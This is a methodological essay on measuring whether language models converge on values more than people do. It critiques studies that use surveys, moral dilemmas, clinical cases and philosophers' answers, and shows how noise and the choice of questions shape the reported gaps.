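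Nguyen and colleagues treated each model as a population by taking its probability of saying "yes" as the share of imaginary people who would say yes. They then scored each claim's commonsensicality in that population and correlated the scores with those from real people. The correlation was 0.41 to 0.43 for the best models and only 0.13 for GPT-4o. The human benchmark is 0.60, the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

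The models fall further short than these figures suggest, because the 0.60 comes from half-sized samples and the models' figures come from the full one. Two full-sized human samples would correlate at about 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75. A model that had learned the public's views exactly would have no sampling error, so by the attenuation formula its correlation with the full sample could reach √0.75, or 0.87. The fair comparison for 0.43 is therefore closer to 0.87 than to 0.60.

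### Ten models and 47 people

Unequal numbers of answers matter even more in *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which makes one of the most striking claims of convergence. The researchers collected 3,000 situations from people asking for advice on Reddit. For each situation, two language models wrote actions that express Schwartz's ten basic values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. In one question, a mother learns that her former partner wants to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on the fun her son will have, or appeal to the family's traditions.

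Huang and colleagues compared ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, with 47 people born and living in the United States. Each respondent's profile was the share of their choices that went to each value. Correlations between profiles ranged from 0.99 to 1.00 for pairs of models and from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

The profiles differ enormously in precision, however. Each person's rests on about 107 choices, drawn at random from the 15,000 questions. Most models answered all 15,000 under five different prompts, which makes 75,000 queries. (Grok 4, which was slow and expensive, answered 7,500.)

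Huang and colleagues chose 107 questions to estimate, to within 15 percentage points, how often a person picks a value when it is on offer. Each value is on offer in four out of ten questions, so the margin on its share of all choices is about six points either way. The usual formula gives a similar margin. With ten values, the average share is 10%, and its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.7 points either way.

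The effect of noise depends on how far apart the ten true shares are. If their standard deviation is four percentage points, the variance is 16 for the real differences and 8.4 for the noise, so the reliability is 16 / (16 + 8.4) = 0.66. Two people with identical values would then correlate at only about 0.66. The four points are an assumption, so the table also shows other values. For the models, the table counts only the 15,000 distinct questions.

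| True spread of the ten shares | Expected correlation, two people with identical values | Expected correlation, two models with identical values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 4 points | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 6 points | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The range from −0.79 to 0.98 also exaggerates the contrast. Ten models form 45 pairs and 47 people form 1,081, and the lowest and highest correlations tend to be more extreme when there are more pairs. Average correlations would be more informative than ranges.

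Noise probably does not explain all the differences among people. If all 47 people had the same values and the expected correlation were 0.66, even the lowest of the 1,081 pairs should rarely fall below about −0.4. Participants also varied widely on a standard 40-item values questionnaire, which everyone answered in full. Most pairs of models correlated above 0.85 on that questionnaire, while Gemini averaged 0.70 with the others. But even there, each model's profile was an average of 50 runs, while each person's came from answering once.

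Averaging the people gives a very different result. The mean human profile on the scenarios correlated with the mean model profile at 0.99, about as high as noise in the human mean would allow. The models therefore rank the ten values almost exactly as the average participant does. Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to models giving more extreme scores in the same order. Always giving the majority answer would have this effect, because it exaggerates common preferences without reordering them.

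Reanalyzing the raw results published by Huang and colleagues could separate the effect of noise from real differences, without new model responses. The reanalysis would draw 107 questions at random for each model, keep one answer to each under one prompt, and correlate the resulting profiles. Repeating this 1,000 times would show how similar the models look when measured as coarsely as people. If the models' average correlation fell to about 0.66, the contrast with people would mostly disappear if people averaged 0.6, but most of it would remain if they averaged 0.2.

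The same data can also be used to compare averages, by splitting the participants at random into two groups of about 23 and correlating the groups' mean profiles. If two individuals' profiles correlate at only 0.3 on average, the two groups' mean profiles should correlate at about 0.91.

A new study could measure how often two people agree by giving everyone the same 107 questions. If each participant received a separate random set, two of them would share fewer than one question on average, too few to compare their choices. Huang and colleagues repeated five questions within each session, with the options reordered, and people made the same choice 69.4% of the time. If that figure is typical and people answer independently each time, two people could not agree on more than 69.4% of the questions on average, however similar their values. Models that agreed more often than that would be more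 alike than any such population of people could be, partly because each model would be more consistent in its own answers.

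## How does the choice of questions change the apparent convergence?

Even when people and models answer the same questions the same number of times, the result depends on which questions the researcher picked. Two careful studies can draw on the same pool of questions and report gaps between models and people that differ more than twofold.

### One pool, two tests

Suppose half the yes/no questions in a large pool are consensus questions, on which people split 95 to 5, and half are contested, with a 55 to 45 split. Two people drawn at random agree 90.5% of the time on a consensus question and 50.5% of the time on a contested one. Suppose also that models always give the majority answer, and therefore always agree with one another.

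| Share of consensus items in the test | Two people agree | Two models agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.825 | 1.00 | 0.175 |
| 50% | 0.705 | 1.00 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.585 | 1.00 | 0.415 |

The top figure for people is 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.505. The models' figure cannot change, so the whole change in the gap comes from the people's figure. No person or model changes an answer between rows, but a reader who saw only the bottom row might conclude that models are remarkably uniform, while one who saw only the top row might think them somewhat more alike than people.

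Models that answered differently would produce different gaps. If they answered at random in the same proportions as people, the gap would be zero on every test. If two models agreed on 90% of the items of each kind, the gap would be 0.075 in the top row and 0.315 in the bottom row. People would agree very slightly more than these two models on a test made up only of consensus items.

### How items reach a study

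Researchers rarely choose their questions at random. The table shows how some common ways of choosing them affect the comparison, assuming that models mostly give the majority answer.

| How items are chosen | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test builders drop items that everyone answers alike | Falls | Changes little | Grows |
| Pollsters ask about live disputes | Falls | Changes little | Grows |
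| Value lists name things that nearly everyone approves of | Rises | Stays high | Shrinks |
| Researchers search for items that divide models | Falls only if the same items divide people | Falls | Usually shrinks, and can reverse |

People who build personality or attitude scales want to tell respondents apart. A yes/no item has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answer yes. The variance is 0.25 if people split evenly but only about 0.05 if they split 95 to 5. Builders therefore tend to drop lopsided items after a trial run, which removes much of what people agree about before any model answers the questionnaire.

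Pollsters ask about matters of public interest, on which the public often disagrees. Their choices of what to ask have shaped the questions used in research on language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, OpinionQA, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The researchers picked polls that covered a range of topics, such as privacy, political views and health, and relied on Pew's experts for the questions. GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers at Anthropic released in the same year, covers many countries, with questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey.

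The choice of topics also affects the human comparison in the OpinionQA study. Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics, the answers of nine older models resembled those of the American public about as much as Democrats' answers resemble Republicans' on climate change. The human figure comes from one topic that divides the parties unusually sharply, while the models' figure covers many topics. Democrats and Republicans would presumably resemble each other more across all the topics, so the comparison is not a human baseline in the sense used here.

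Value lists increase apparent convergence, because most people and models approve of the same abstract values. Disagreement can appear when a question sets these values against something else. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from one of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, sometimes during civil unrest or a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and scored eleven models from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Average scores varied most in Zulu, from 1.74 for a Claude model to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B, though poor translation may explain some of the difference.

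The form of the answer also affected how closely the models matched people. Samway and colleagues also gave 20 of the scenarios to four people. When the models replied with a number, none differed significantly from these people. When they replied with a paragraph, which another model then scored, nine of the eleven differed significantly, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more than the people had. With so few people and scenarios, however, finding no significant difference in the numerical answers is weak evidence that models and people agree.

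### Searching for disagreement

Some researchers deliberately look for questions that divide models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They reasoned that an unclear specification leaves models free to respond in different ways, so disagreement between models should point to the unclear passages.

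Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. The researchers then added versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which they identified a more varied subset of 300,000.

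Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to every scenario. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed each model's response on that scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve placements for each of the scenario's two values and used the higher one as the disagreement score. They kept scenarios with a score of at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

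Over 70,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced wide divergence across most models, but that is only about 23% of a set written to force hard choices. On more than 220,000 scenarios, or 73%, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. A scenario can meet this second criterion even if only one of the twelve models differs and the other eleven respond alike, in which case 55 of the 66 pairs still match.

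A side result of the study shows how much the selection of scenarios can change the apparent convergence. Three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. The table gives the share of scenarios on which all five received the same verdict, with unclear cases counted as failures.

| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | All five comply | All five fail | Same verdict for all five |
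|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% | 77.2% |
| Selected for disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% | 42.9% |
| Selected for disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% | 23.0% |

The same five models look fairly similar in the top row and very different in the bottom row. This isn't a flaw in Zhang and colleagues' work, because they were looking for faults in specifications, not estimating how often models agree. But anyone who used the selected scenarios to measure convergence would greatly underestimate it.

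Searching for questions that divide models can even reverse a comparison with people. Suppose that people split 70 to 30 on every item in a pool, and so agree 58% of the time, while models are unanimous on nine items in ten and evenly split on the tenth. Models then agree about 95% of the time across the whole pool, but only about half the time on the items that divide them, which is less often than people do. The disagreement score used by Zhang and colleagues compares models only with one another, so it does not measure whether the selected scenarios would also divide people.

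### Five hundred clear cases

Two 2026 studies each asked people and models the same questions, but they chose those questions with nearly opposite aims. Machidon and colleagues started from ETHICS, a public collection of moral test questions, and took 100 items from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (here, duties and excuses), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. They kept short, clear items whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than facts or telltale words. They acknowledge that the set is curated and that their own judgment may have influenced it.

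On these items, the annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.881, so even models that always agreed with each other could have exceeded it by only 11.9 percentage points.

The gap also depends greatly on whether the question asks for a verdict or a reason. On the deontology items, for example, respondents classified an excuse for not doing something as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. On some items they could also name several moral principles, and the table shows the share of those principles that two respondents had in common.

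| What respondents gave | Two people | Two frontier models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all items | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.033 |
| Status of the excuse, deontology | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.135 |
| Principles, commonsense morality (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.267 |
| Principles, deontology (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.213 |

In one deontology item, a driver who should pay at a toll booth offers the excuse that the car is stolen. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. This difference was typical of the deontology items, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%) and frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

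Low agreement among people does not always produce a large gap. People agreed on the reason for only 73% of the justice items, but models agreed hardly more often. We can therefore calculate from the two tests how large a gap could be, but not whether models will agree often enough to produce it. The two bottom rows use a different measure, so their gaps are not strictly comparable with the others.

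### Fifty hard ones

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses cases intended to be ones on which reasonable doctors would differ. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, each with two possible recommendations that set at least two of four principles of medical ethics against each other. The principles are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Automatic checks screened for cases in which both recommendations were defensible and no clinical guideline settled the matter.

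Of the 287 cases that passed these checks, physicians had time to review only 110. They rejected 60, for instance because the answer depended mainly on medical evidence or the dilemma seemed contrived, and edited 24 of the remaining 50, often heavily. In one of the final cases, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. The doctor must either place a new central line and keep the baby on the ventilator, or remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care.

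Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered all 50 cases, and twelve models answered each case ten times in the role of an experienced physician. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. Fleiss' kappa among the physicians was 0.244. Because the order of the two options was random, agreement expected by chance should be close to 50%, so this kappa means that two physicians agreed about 62% of the time on average.

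Agreement ranged from 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians and from 60% to 92% for pairs of models. Even the two models that agreed least agreed about as often as an average pair of physicians. Each model's answer was its most common one over ten runs, while each physician answered once. This probably raised the models' agreement only slightly, because a typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on 82% of the cases.

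Siding with the majority of physicians cannot fully explain why the models agree so much here. A model that always did so would agree with an average physician on about three quarters of the cases, and with some physicians on many more. The actual agreement between a model and a physician ranged from 28% to 76%, so no model can have followed the majority throughout.

### Uniform decisions, varied priorities

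Chandak and colleagues nevertheless found the models' values to be about as varied as the physicians'. They estimated each respondent's priorities with the equation

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Each Δ runs from −2 to 2 and measures how much more option 1 favours one of the four principles than option 2 does. The fitting procedure finds the weights w that best reproduce the respondent's choices. A further step converts these weights into shares that add up to 1, which make up the respondent's value profile.

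Eight of the twelve models were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two profiles averaged 0.100 for models and 0.114 for physicians, a difference well within the margin of error.

Similar decisions can produce different profiles because each profile condenses 50 choices into four numbers. Two models that agree on 40 cases may get quite different weights because of the other ten, and two physicians with similar weights may still decide many cases differently. Models can therefore agree with one another on decisions more than physicians do, even if their profiles are as diverse as the physicians' profiles.

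All twelve models, however, gave autonomy a smaller share than the median physician's 0.344, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians did. A measure of distance does not pick up this shared tendency, so models can be inside the physicians' range and still all lean the same way.

This lean is tentative because it depends on judgments about which option favours which principle. When eight physicians made these judgments afresh, the top-ranked value changed for half of the models. The finding that most models are within the physicians' range is also tentative, because a second statistical method, which estimated all the profiles jointly, gave eight of the twelve models a more than 85% probability of being outside it.

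The difference between 88% agreement among annotators and 62% among physicians cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of items, because the respondents, the subject and the length of the cases also differ. A cleaner test would compare the 24 closely divided clinical cases with the other 26, using the same physicians and models. Chandak and colleagues have published the answers, so anyone could do this. They found that individual models were about as consistent on cases that divided physicians as on those that did not, but two models can each be consistent and still disagree with each other.

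### When the researcher decides what is ambiguous

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to cover both clear and difficult cases. For the clear set, they had GPT-4 write 1,142 scenarios in which one action was meant to be clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. They removed duplicates, had three annotators check each remaining scenario, and kept the 687 that most annotators found clear. For the ambiguous set, they wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, had another OpenAI model produce 2,000 more in the same style, and reviewed these themselves to arrive at 680.

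Most of the 28 models chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were unsure in the ambiguous ones. But GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had definite preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and the preferences of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.75.

There is no human figure to compare with this apparent convergence on questions that divide people, because Scherrer and colleagues asked annotators which moral rules each action in the ambiguous scenarios broke, not which action they would choose. Some of these scenarios surely divide people, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Others may not, such as whether to accept a friend's offer to write your final paper for money, or whether to expose an employer who is illegally using banned pesticides. If most people would turn down the offer and expose the employer, a set that mixes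 such items with real dilemmas will produce a fairly high correlation between any two respondents, because the average answers differ so much from item to item.

The researchers also selected the models, setting aside those that were inconsistent or unsure and then grouping the rest by similarity. The figure of 0.75 therefore describes the most similar group they found, not commercial models in general. The study is still a useful warning that an item is contested only if people disagree about it, however difficult it seems to its author.

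### What researchers can do about selection

The most direct remedy is to define a population of questions and draw a random sample from it. The population could be every question in one round of a survey, or every request for advice posted on a forum in a given year. If contested questions are rare, the researcher can include extra ones and then give each one less weight in the average. For instance, if 80% of the population is consensus questions, a test with 100 consensus and 100 contested questions would give the right human figure of 0.825 if the consensus questions counted for 80% of the average.

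Drawing scenarios at random helps only if the pool they come from is relevant. The random scenarios of Zhang and colleagues come from a pool in which rare values appear as often as common ones, so they are not a sample of what users ask. The selected sets are even further from ordinary use. To remove near-duplicates, the researchers picked scenarios that were as unlike one another as possible, with extra weight for disagreement, which favours unusual requests.

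Studies can also report agreement separately for each level of human consensus, for example for items with a majority over 90%, from 70 to 90%, and under 70%. Readers can then calculate the overall result for any mix of items they consider realistic. If models agree with one another more than people do at every level, no mix can reverse that finding.

A study should measure human agreement using different people from those whose answers it used to sort the items. Suppose a researcher takes the half-and-half pool from the worked example, asks three people about each item, and keeps the items on which all three agree. About 86% of the consensus items survive, but so do 26% of the contested ones, by chance. Human agreement measured from the same three people's answers would be 100%, because they agree on every remaining item. New respondents would agree on only about 81% of these items.

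Dividing the models' rate of disagreement by the people's can also make a result less dependent on the mix of items. Suppose that two models disagree half as often as two people on every item. The gap in agreement is then about 0.09 on the test with 80% consensus items and 0.21 on the one with 20%, but the ratio is 0.5 on both. For the verdicts that Machidon and colleagues collected, the ratio is 0.088/0.119, or 0.74, so frontier models disagreed with each other about three quarters as often as people did. The ratio will still change with the mix if models are especially uniform on one sort of item, and it is unstable when people hardly ever disagree.

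Confidence intervals should treat the items as a random sample, because a different set would have given a different result. In the half-and-half pool, pair agreement among people has a standard deviation of 0.2 across items. A test of 50 items therefore has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.2/√50, or about 5.5 percentage points, however many people answer it. With 500 items the margin is 1.8 points. Chandak and colleagues resampled physicians but not cases when they calculated intervals for the models' distance from the physicians' pooled profile, so those intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of cases.

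When questions are resampled to calculate a confidence interval, variants of the same question should stay together. The 1,152 scenarios of Samway and colleagues, for example, are 144 scenarios in eight languages, so the sample size is at most 144. The interval also doesn't correct for biased selection, because resampling 50 hand-picked dilemmas can only indicate what other dilemmas picked in the same way might have shown.

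Finally, researchers can choose the items before seeing any of the models' answers. If they need to search for divisive items, they can search with one group of models and measure agreement in another. This prevents them from choosing items that happen to support a conclusion, but it doesn't make the items neutral. GPT-5.2 wrote the first drafts of the clinical cases and was also one of the twelve models tested. The three models that wrote scenarios for Zhang and colleagues were also among the models that answered them. A dilemma that a model writes to be balanced may still reflect that model's biases, so it would be safer if people, or models outside the comparison, wrote the items.

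### Is there a natural population of value questions?

One could object that a random sample requires a population, and that no list of all value questions exists. Anyone can invent more, split one into ten, or add a detail that turns an easy case into a hard one. Scherrer and colleagues had a similar problem with wording. They wanted each model's average answer over all the ways of asking a question, but found it hard to say how often real users would choose each way. They concluded that the analyst has to decide, and that different decisions can lead to different results. They gave equal weight to three templates, each listing the two possible actions in both orders.

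No single number can express how far models agree about values in general, but a study can report one for a stated set of questions, and its purpose often suggests which set to use. If the concern is that millions of people will get the same advice, the study should sample the requests people actually make, including the many easy ones. A study of whether models would all take one side in public controversies should sample controversies, where people are likely to agree much less.

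Reporting results separately for each level of human consensus reduces the effect of question choice but does not eliminate it. Two questions can divide people equally and still differ in other ways. For example, physicians may split 60 to 40 over whether to keep a newborn on a ventilator, and the public may split 60 to 40 over a tax. Even if models all gave the same answer about the newborn, they might disagree about the tax.

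## On value surveys, do models agree more than people do?

The World Values Survey avoids part of the problem with hand-picked questions, because social scientists chose its items to study people, not models. About 95,000 people answered its seventh round between 2017 and 2022, and several studies have given the same items to language models. Most of these studies measure how far a model's answers are from people's, or how much one model's answers vary, rather than how much models agree with each other.

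### 106 models and 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* is the largest comparison, with 23 closed models and 83 open ones. The researchers put 242 survey items to each model in 625 imagined situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. The situations combine four kinds of pressure, such as economic hardship and a strict social hierarchy, at five levels each (5⁴ = 625).

The researchers then converted all answers into scores for Schwartz's ten basic values. Five language models voted on which values each item expresses. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the matching items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person is represented by a point with ten coordinates, a country by a cloud of these points, and a model by a cloud with one point for each situation.

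To compare two clouds, the researchers treated both as bell-shaped and calculated the 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂. For a single value, the formula is

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is a cloud's mean and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then W₂² = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so W₂ is 0.32, and nine tenths of the squared distance comes from the means. The version for ten values also has one part for the distance between the centres and one for differences in spread and shape.

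The two countries furthest apart are separated by a W₂ distance of 0.484. Most models are further than that from their nearest country, and about 92% of the squared distance comes from differences in the means. The researchers conclude that advanced models have "crystallised" around a narrow set of values outside the human range.

But two models can be far from every country and also far from each other. The main results don't include W₂ between models, but they give each model's distance from the average person worldwide, which is enough to calculate a minimum distance between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from that average, and Doubao 1.5, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, is 0.536 from it. These two models must therefore be at least 0.969 apart, twice the largest distance between countries.

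Other models may well be close together. GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2 are all between 0.92 and 0.98 from the human average, and all four score highest on stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty. Similar distances from the average don't prove that the models are close to each other, since they could differ from it in different ways. The study's maps show tight groups of models, but the researchers drew them with UMAP, which reduces ten dimensions to two. UMAP tends to keep close neighbours together but can distort longer distances.

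### What do the ten scores measure?

The human scores cast doubt on the conversion from items to values. The average respondent scores highest on universalism, followed by power and conformity, but Schwartz and Bardi found that power ranks last almost everywhere. The items that the five models assigned to power probably measure something else or are easy to agree with.

In one of the researchers' own examples, all five models linked the question of how important friends are in a person's life to stimulation and conformity. In Schwartz's theory, friendship belongs under benevolence. The researchers treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models with similar training can share a mistake.

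The comparison has some use even if the conversion is poor, because a model that answered every item as a typical person does would still score close to people, provided that both sets of answers were converted the same way. But the scores are hard to interpret as values. For example, a high score for stimulation may partly reflect a model rating friends as very important.

Two other features of the design could increase the measured distance between models and people. First, survey respondents answered without an imagined situation, while models were given situations, only one of which, out of 625, has all four pressures at their lowest level. The study found that one of these pressures, social norms, significantly affected scores on eight of the ten values. Second, the printed scoring formula for people averages the item scores, while the one for models adds them up and counts some items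 negatively. If the researchers' code also treats those items differently for people and models, part of the distance is an artefact.

### One model in 625 situations is not a nation

The study also found that 11 of 21 representative models vary less than any national group. It measured variation by summing the variances of the ten scores. A nation's variance comes from many people who each answered once, while a model's comes from a single respondent in many situations. The human counterpart, one person answering the survey 625 times and imagining a new situation each time, would surely vary less than a nation too. Perhaps more surprisingly, the other ten models vary at least as much as the most uniform nation.

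The scoring also hides some of the models' variation. For each item, the researchers averaged the possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, rather than drawing one answer. A model that is equally likely to choose the lowest and the highest answer scores 0.5 every time, with a variance of zero, whereas a population split evenly between those two answers has the largest variance possible.

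Drawing single answers would probably not solve the problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model to answer according to seven given distributions. The model gave a single answer in over 94% of calls, and changing the temperature did not correct this.

Simulating a whole population doesn't reproduce the spread of human answers either. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the answers of simulated respondents from Singapore had only 23 to 24% of the standard deviation of real World Values Survey answers. On eight of the 27 items, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. The exception was homosexuality, where the figure was 66 to 70%. The study suggests that the models identified it as the one moral question that openly divides Singapore.

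### Which answers go together?

A simulated population could match the average and spread of people's answers to every question and still combine the answers differently. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, by Jindřich Libovický, measures this difference. Suppose that half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and that the same half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that answers each question by a separate coin toss matches both averages, but the correlation between its two answers is 0 instead of 1.

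Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and treated each conversation as one respondent. For every pair of questions, he calculated the correlation between the answers, first across conversations and then across people in a given country. The self-correlation distance between the two sets of correlations r and s is, apart from scaling,

D = √( Σ (rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)² )

where the sum covers all pairs of questions i and j. The table compares this with the mean squared difference between average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' figures are for American respondents.

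| Compared groups | Difference in average answers | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two human populations | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 |

When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were as close to the Americans' as those of another Western country. But the correlations between its answers followed a very different pattern from people's and were much stronger overall. Across all models, languages and countries, a closer match on the averages tended to go with a worse match on the correlations (r = −0.39).

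This shows that a model can match people's average answers without being a realistic population, but not that models agree more than people do. In the example of religion and mothers, two random people agree on each question half the time, and so do two conversations whose answers are coin tosses. The people agree on both questions or on neither, while the conversations often agree on just one. Correlations between questions can reveal opposing camps, but not the average level of agreement.

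The distances for models probably include more noise too. Libovický recommends dozens of conversations per model. With 50, an estimate of a true correlation of zero would typically be off by about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the survey's 2,596 Americans. A fairer human baseline would use equally few people. Each conversation also contained the whole questionnaire, so a model's earlier answers could influence its later ones.

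### Models in the role of philosophers

Professional philosophers disagree a lot, which makes them a demanding test. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used 277 philosophers' answers to 100 questions on topics from free will to capital punishment. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Llama 3.1 they trained further on philosophers' answers.

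Each prompt described a real philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked the model to answer as that person rather than for itself. The temperature was zero, so random sampling added no variation.

On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the average variance per question was 0.062 among the philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 among a model's imitations of them, depending on the model. The typical difference between two respondents, calculated as the square root of twice the variance, was 0.35 for two philosophers and 0.23 to 0.29 for two imitations by the same model. One step on the scale, such as from "lean toward" to "accept", is 0.25. Shi and Haupt's project page gives a wider gap, with a variance of 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for models.

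These figures compare philosophers' answers with the answers one model attributes to philosophers. The study does not calculate how often two models agree, and this cannot be worked out from its variances. If one model's philosophers all accepted free will and another's all rejected it, both sets of answers would have zero variance, but the models would never agree.

A good guesser would also lose some variety, because it would give philosophers with similar profiles the same answer, the most common one. More detailed profiles help. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which models given two-hour interviews with people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers.

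However, the models exaggerated the differences between specialisms beyond what sensible guessing would produce, even though their answers varied too little overall. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' imitations, the average gap was 69 points.

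Shi and Haupt also report that the models connect philosophical positions in different ways from philosophers, but the human data are sparse because the philosophers left 81% of the answers blank. If they skipped questions independently, only about ten of the 277 philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19²). Correlations based on ten people are so unreliable that even a second group of philosophers might match the first one poorly.

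Models' answers also vary less than people's when the models play other experts. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), models played physicists and philosophers of science and rated 30 statements. Their average ratings differed from the human ones by 8.4% and 8.9%, but the human ratings consistently had larger standard deviations.

*LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal test that asked models for their own views. Several models took the philosophers' survey five times each. They accepted that consciousness poses a "hard problem" in 90% of their answers, compared with 62% of philosophers. If all the other answers were rejections, two random answers from the models would agree 82% of the time, and two random philosophers would agree 53% of the time. On some questions the models were unanimous. All of them accepted that some knowledge does not depend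 on experience, and none would push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others.

These results suggest that models agree with each other more than philosophers do. However, the author picked out these results as notable, so they are not a fair sample of the questions. The five runs of each model are also not independent.

### Do questionnaires describe a model at all?

A more basic objection is that a questionnaire written for people may reveal little about how a model behaves. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. For each model, they compared two rankings of Schwartz's ten values, one from a standard questionnaire and one from how likely the model was to write certain replies to users.

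The replies came from an existing collection of 520 possible responses to 104 real queries. The collection's 681 raters had judged how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had filled in a values questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing tradition if people who cared more about tradition identified with it more (a correlation of at least 0.30). A model's score for tradition is the average log probability it assigns to those replies.

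A 40-item and a 21-item version of the questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the replies, at 0.31 for the longer version and 0.28 for the shorter one. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they would identify with.

Song and colleagues attribute the difference partly to questionnaire wording that makes it easy to tell which value an item is about. A model can then give a consistent and socially acceptable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same value became less consistent.

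People and models took slightly different tests. People judged whether a reply matched their thinking, whereas the models' scores depend on how likely the models were to write that reply word for word. That probability depends on style and length as well as values, although the gap remained when the researchers corrected for length. The figure of 0.74 is also a generous standard, because it comes from comparing two versions of one questionnaire.

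Even so, the objection limits what we can infer from agreement on a questionnaire. If two models had identical questionnaire profiles, and each profile correlated at 0.3 with that model's replies, the shared profile would account for a correlation of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between the two models' replies. The replies could still be similar for other reasons. The models tested by Huang and colleagues had almost identical profiles when choosing actions in everyday scenarios, so we can't conclude that models behave differently from one another just because a questionnaire predicts their behavior poorly.

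Bias in questionnaire answers could also directly raise agreement among models. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. If models all tend to play down power when a question is plainly about it, they will look more alike on questionnaires than in use. People give flattering answers too, but the human baseline corrects for this bias only if people show it to the same extent.

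### The comparison still missing

Surveys provide fairly good evidence that models often differ from the average person, and that one model's answers vary less than a population's, even when it plays many different people. The evidence that different models agree with one another more than people do is weaker. Noise in the human profiles weakens the contrast that Huang and colleagues found, and the models in Pothugunta and Lalor's study were predicting other people's answers.

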